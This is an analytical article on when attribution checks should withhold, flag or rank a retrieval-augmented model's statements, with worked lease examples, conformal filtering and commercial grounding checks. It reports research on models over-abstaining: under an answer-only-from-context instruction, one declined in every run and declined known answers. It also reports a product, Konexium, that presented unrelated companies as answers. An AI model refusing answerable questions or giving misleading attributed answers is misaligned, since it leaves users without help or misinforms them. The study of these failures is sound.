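| 1% | 3% | 35 | 9.8 |
| 8% | 20% | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 41% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The example check is probably better than the one in ContextCite's verification test, where AUROC ranged from about 0.56 to 0.74. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.74 that flagged 25% of right answers would catch about 59% of wrong ones. If 8% of answers were wrong, c would have to exceed 4.8 for waiting to be worthwhile.

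### The reader's time and the stakes

The rule treats a correct flag as free, but a person who has to read the attributed passages spends the same time whether or not the statement is faulty. Let k be the cost of that reading, L the loss from relying on a faulty statement, and h the share of faults that the reader recognizes. Ignoring sound statements that the reader wrongly rejects, checking pays when

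P × h × L > k

where P is now the chance that the statement in question is faulty.

Suppose the tenant values an hour at $25. Reading the full pages around three attributed sentences takes about six minutes, or $2.60. If the email does not count as notice, the tenant might owe another month's rent, say $1,500. Even if the tenant recognized only half of all faults, reading would be worth the time whenever the chance of a fault exceeded 0.35%. The base rate of faults is 8%, so the tenant should read the passages behind every statement with this much at stake, flagged or not.

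A flag affects which statements are worth checking only when the stakes are lower. In the worked example, 20% of the flagged statements are faulty, compared with 3.4% of the unflagged ones (24 of 714). With the same reading cost and the same reader, a flagged statement is worth checking if an error would cost more than about $27, and an unflagged one if it would cost more than about $155. The tenant should therefore check only the flagged statements when an error would cost between those amounts.

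Attribution helps the tenant mainly by making the answer cheaper to check. Reading the whole lease takes a little over four hours, or about $105. With an 8% chance of a fault in each of three statements, that is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $440, even if the tenant catches every fault. With the attributed passages, checking all three statements is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $65, even if the tenant misses half of the faults.

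The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the tenant does next. In the lease example, the gate held back the false sentence about email and the true one about rent. If the tenant takes 20 minutes to find page 74 by hand, the false alarm costs about $8, and missing the email error would cost about 180 times as much. The example has only three invented sentences, so it can't show how often a gate's flags would be correct. At these costs, though, the gate would pay for itself even if fewer than one flag in a hundred were correct.

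### A test on citations for claims from memory

Abbas and colleagues used the precision rule to test whether flagging would be worthwhile when the fault is a citation attached to a claim from the model's memory. They called a claim honest if its presentation matched its origin. When a system cites everything, only the claims it took from the passages are honest. Flagging a claim therefore corrects an error if the claim came from memory and introduces one if it came from the passages.

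They ranked claims by their detector's score and flagged the most suspicious ones, varying the share flagged. When a wrong flag did as much harm as a correct flag did good, flagging produced no gain on any of the six models at any share. Precision had to exceed 50%, but it peaked at 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B. On a separate set of questions with longer answers, honesty rose by about two percentage points, but that gain came from three correct flags and one wrong one.

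Flagging helped more when a missed fault cost more. At a ratio of three to one, it cut total costs by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce them for the other three models. The largest saving was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B at five to one, with 35% of its claims flagged. About a fifth of the claims in that test came from memory, so the saving implies that about 39% of the flagged claims came from memory and that the flags caught about two thirds of all memory claims. This saving came from the best of all the shares tried, and a system that had to choose a share in advance would probably save less.

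Claims from a model's memory can be true, and in this experiment they usually were. A check that withheld them would have blocked the correct date for *Smokey and the Bandit* and allowed the false claim that the iPhone was released in 1967.

When the fault is a wrong answer rather than a claim from memory, every number in the rule changes. A missed fault usually does more harm, since a false statement about notice can cost the reader a month's rent, while a true one with a misleading citation may do no harm. The base rate becomes the share of statements that are wrong, which may be higher or lower than the share from memory. The check also has to change, because a detector built to find claims from memory can't be expected to catch a misread page. The result is therefore a good reason not to flag claims just because they seem to come from memory, but it is little evidence for or against a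 gate in which someone reads the attributed passages.

### Systems that decline to answer

Researchers were building models that withhold poorly supported answers before ChatGPT existed. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. A separate reward model, trained on human ratings, scored each answer, and GopherCite declined to answer if the score was below a threshold. This worked better than using a threshold on the probability GopherCite assigned to its own answer.

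Human raters counted an answer as good if it was plausible and the quotation supported it. Declining to answer the lowest-scoring third of questions raised the share of good answers from 80% to 90% on a subset of Natural Questions, and from 67% to 80% on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, this avoids about 13 bad answers and loses about 20 good ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a missing good one. On ELI5 it avoids about 20 bad answers and loses about 14 good ones, so it is worthwhile even if a bad answer does somewhat less harm than a missing good one. Declining worked better on ELI5 partly because there were more bad answers to remove.

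Menick and colleagues' raters judged whether the evidence supported an answer, not whether it influenced the answer or whether the answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they rated 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. A check based on these ratings would pass many false answers.

A gate can also check the context before looking at the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency 93% of the time on 115 difficult examples. Such a gate could catch an invented pet deposit, because the lease doesn't mention one. It would pass the email sentence, where the model misread the lease, because the lease does explain how tenants must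 give notice.

Models are poor at deciding on their own when to decline a question. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text but only 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is justified, since the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models still answered many questions incorrectly.

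Withholding every answer with insufficient context would block too many right answers, though. The larger models were right on 35% to 62% of those questions, by drawing on memory, filling small gaps or guessing between a few options. At 62%, the gate would block at least 62 right answers for every 38 wrong ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 1.6 times as much harm as a missing right one.

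Joren and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. They then withheld the answers with the highest predicted risk of error. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% in the cases where it helped. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. With Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18% of the time, adding the sufficiency label produced no gain.

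The simplest way to require attribution is to instruct the model to answer only from the context, but this can make it withhold correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model given this instruction and three true but irrelevant passages abstained in all 147 runs. With no context and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly, about six percentage points better than with ordinary retrieved passages. When the search failed to find the answer, the model replied "Not enough information" to questions it could otherwise answer, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The questions were about well-known people and things, so the loss would be smaller for questions about a private lease, which the model could not have memorized.

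An instruction also gives little protection when a passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, so the only correct response was to abstain. Prompting did not get the models to abstain. The altered passage appears to answer the question, so a model that follows the instruction has no reason to abstain.

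### Removing claims until an error limit holds

Conformal filtering removes individual claims instead of whole answers, and comes with a statistical guarantee. It needs a score for each claim and a calibration set, which is a collection of questions whose claims someone has already labeled as supported or unsupported. It then works as follows:

1. For each calibration question, find the highest score that any unsupported claim received.
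2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. With n calibration questions and a target of 90%, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score at least as high as the threshold.

With 30 calibration questions, the threshold is the 28th-lowest score. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, the highest score among its unsupported claims is equally likely to fall in any of 31 positions relative to the 30 calibration scores. In 28 of those positions, or 90.3% of the time, it is below the threshold and the filter removes every unsupported claim.

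*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested this on answers that GPT-6 Luna and Llama-3.1-8B wrote after searching for evidence as agents. The study used 60 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna. An answer survives if at least one claim remains.

| Target | Natural Questions: answers surviving | Fully supported, of those | TriviaQA: answers surviving | Fully supported, of those |
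|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

At the 95% target, 11% of the surviving answers to Natural Questions still contain an unsupported claim. The guarantee still holds because the method counts an empty answer as fully supported. The filter emptied 83% of the answers, so about 98% of all answers meet the standard. But a reader who sees only the surviving answers might reasonably expect 95% of those to be fully supported. The target is also not the share of true claims within an answer, as Rehman and Yeh's earlier *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

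Each increase in the target is harder to justify than the last. The next table gives the approximate change per 100 Natural Questions answers. The last column shows how many times as harmful an answer with an unsupported claim must be as the loss of a fully supported answer for the increase to be worthwhile.

| Change in target | Answers with unsupported claims avoided | Fully supported answers lost | Harm ratio needed |
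|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to 80% | 17 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 80% to 90% | 9 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 6 | 28 | 4.6 |

The 80% target is worth using for almost anyone, while raising it to 95% makes sense only when errors have serious consequences. Even these figures overstate how well the filter works, because an answer counts as fully supported if one supported claim survives, and that claim may not be the one that answered the question. At the 95% target, only 11% of the claims remained.

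A better scoring method might lose fewer answers. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by multiplying its similarity in meaning to a passage by that passage's similarity to the search query. But a claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it, as the email sentence resembles page 58. The same model wrote the answers and labeled the claims, and the sample was small, with 60 questions per benchmark.

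The guarantee requires the labels to be correct and the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another would not change the probabilities. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when these conditions fail, using open models. When calibration used claims from GPT-4 but the claims being filtered came from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when plausible false claims replaced some true ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the share to the target, but left many more outputs empty.

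Chen and colleagues also found that small entailment models scored claims as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. So a strict attribution check need not be slow, but a company would have to recalibrate it when the model changes or users start asking different questions.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may not hold for each topic. If a tenth of the questions were about leases, and 70% of the answers to those met the standard while 98% of the others did, the overall rate would still be just over 95%. Methods that calibrate separately for each group of questions address this, but they require groups defined in advance and labeled examples from each.

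### Gates in commercial products

Cloud companies sell support checks that developers can run on a model's answer before users see it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one that compares each sentence of an answer with up to 200 reference texts. In under half a second, it returns citations and a support score from 0 to 1. It treats a partly supported sentence as unsupported, so a sentence naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic* gets no citation, because only Winslet was in it.

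The default threshold for a citation is 0.6, but a sentence at that threshold does not necessarily have a 60% chance of being supported. Google Cloud says the score for a whole answer "loosely approximates" the share of supported claims, which is not enough for a developer to work out the precision at 0.6. An average also hides individual errors. An answer with nine supported sentences and one false one could score about 0.9, and the false one might be the sentence about email. Google Cloud can return a score for each sentence, which suits a gate better.

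AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a check that blocks responses scoring below a threshold the customer chooses. AWS suggests a high threshold for uses such as finance, where customers tolerate fewer errors, and warns that this will block more responses. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*, a customer can also set the check to report failures without blocking responses. That setting would let a company measure precision on its own answers before the check blocks any. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check is for summarizing, paraphrasing and answering questions, and its Classic tier does not cover conversations.

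Both products check support, not influence, so neither would point the tenant to page 58 as the origin of the email sentence.

More checks don't guarantee fewer errors. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested three systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 150 questions about companies in six African countries. One simple system searched a fixed set of pages by keyword, and another searched the web. Both had instructions to cite a source for every value and to give no value if no source contained one. The third system, Konexium, was an unreleased product that worked in several steps, with checks meant to make it abstain when the evidence was weak.

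| System | Claims supported by the cited page, average per question | Answerable details about named companies that it got right | Cost of 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 98% | 63% | About $0.05 |
| Web search | 98% | 78% | $0.09, plus search fees |
| Konexium | 68% | 0% | About $0.93 |

The simple systems also gave no details about 24 companies that did not exist. Konexium did no research on most questions about a named company, including those about 19 of the 24 fictitious companies. When it did research, it usually reported companies other than the one named. For example, it returned 17 real firms of other kinds when asked about the invented Benue Crestline Agro Industries. Its checks examined each company it found, but none established that it was the company in the question.

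A gate for leases could make the same mistake. Suppose a tenant asks how to give notice, and the model answers, "The landlord can send notices by email." Page 58 fully supports that sentence, but it doesn't answer the tenant's question. The gate therefore has to compare the statement with the question as well as the source.

Konexium is a single product, and most of its failures come from a design flaw, not gating itself. A language model judged whether claims were supported, and the attempt to validate its judgments with human annotators failed. The two annotators often marked a claim as supported because the page described the company in the claim, even though that was not the company in the question. But the simple systems show that a plain instruction to abstain can work when the evidence is missing.

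### Withhold, flag or rank?

A company that has an attribution check can withhold the statements that fail, flag them for a person to read, or show every statement, ranked by which to check first. The table shows the results of these policies for the 1,000 statements in the worked example, 80 of which are faulty, assuming that people reading the evidence do as well as the students who used PageGuide. Those students caught 70% of wrong answers, accepted 86% of right ones and took 67 seconds per answer.

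| Policy | Faulty statements relied on | Sound statements lost | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 0 | None |
| Withhold all 286 flagged statements | 24 | 230 | None |
| A person reads all 286 | 41 | 32 | 5.3 hours |
| A person reads only 100 of the flagged statements | 66 | 11 | 1.9 hours |
| A person reads all 1,000 statements | 24 | 129 | 18.6 hours |

Withholding stops 17 more faulty statements than flagging does, but loses 198 more sound ones. Reading time aside, withholding is better only if missing a faulty statement does about 12 times as much harm as losing a sound one. Reading everything stops as many faulty statements as withholding and loses about 100 fewer sound ones, so withholding makes most sense when nobody has time to read.

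Waiting for an attribution check also makes sense when the user can't check the answer. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin et al., 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory loss that answers questions about past conversations and abstains when no stored record supports an answer. If the assistant invented a dosing interval, the user would have no memory of their own to check it against. The tenant, however, can check the lease, so hiding the sentence about rent would only remove a useful pointer.

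Ranking suits people with a fixed amount of time to check statements. They would find about 20 faulty statements by reading 100 flagged ones, compared with about eight by reading 100 at random. They would find more if a score separated the worst flagged statements from the rest. Ranking also withholds nothing, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

Attribution can leave a reader with less to read, even when it doesn't judge any statement. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches more than 500,000 company documents. After the system answers, GPT-5.4 selects the documents that support the answer. This selection cut the average number of documents shown from 5.00 to 2.31 and didn't affect answer quality, because the answer was already fixed. If the documents are of similar length, the reader has less than half as much to read, but would miss any conflicting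 document that GPT-5.4 left out.

People may perform worse with a gate than the table assumes. Half of the answers in the PageGuide study were wrong, compared with one in five flagged statements here. Readers may pay less attention to flags when most are false alarms. They may also be less careful with unflagged statements, 3.4% of which are faulty in this example.

### What calibrating the scores would take

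To apply the precision rule to one statement, a reader needs to know the chance that it is faulty. If a score is calibrated, 80% of the statements that score 0.8 are sound, so a statement with that score has a 20% chance of being faulty. Attribution scores are not calibrated. A leave-one-out score of 2.2 could belong to a sentence that page 31 fully supports or to the false sentence about email.

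Turning an attribution score into the probability of a fault would require a sample of statements that someone has checked against the documents. A logistic regression like Joren and colleagues' could then estimate that probability from the attribution score, a support checker's verdict, and the probability the model assigns to the statement without the documents. The sample would have to be labeled for the fault that matters, because a score calibrated to predict whether a statement came from the model's memory would not give the chance that the statement is wrong.

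A company would need about 250 labeled flags to estimate a precision of 20% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The example check flags 29% of statements, so the company would have to run it on about 860 statements to get that many. It would also need to label some unflagged statements to estimate how many faults the check misses.

Estimating the share of claims that come from memory may require labels. Abbas and colleagues tried to do it without them by fitting two overlapping groups to the detector's scores, but the estimates were unstable and far too high. Even with 150 labels, the estimate was off by 4.2 percentage points, about half of the 8.2% rate they measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

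Conformal filtering avoids part of the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. It still needs labeled calibration questions, and stricter targets need more of them. With 30 questions, the highest target it can meet without removing every claim is 30/31, or about 97%. A 99% target needs at least 99 questions.

The tenant cannot calibrate anything with only one lease and three sentences. A letting agent with hundreds of leases could, and so could the company that makes the tool. But probabilities calibrated on standard leases might be wrong for a lease with unusual terms.
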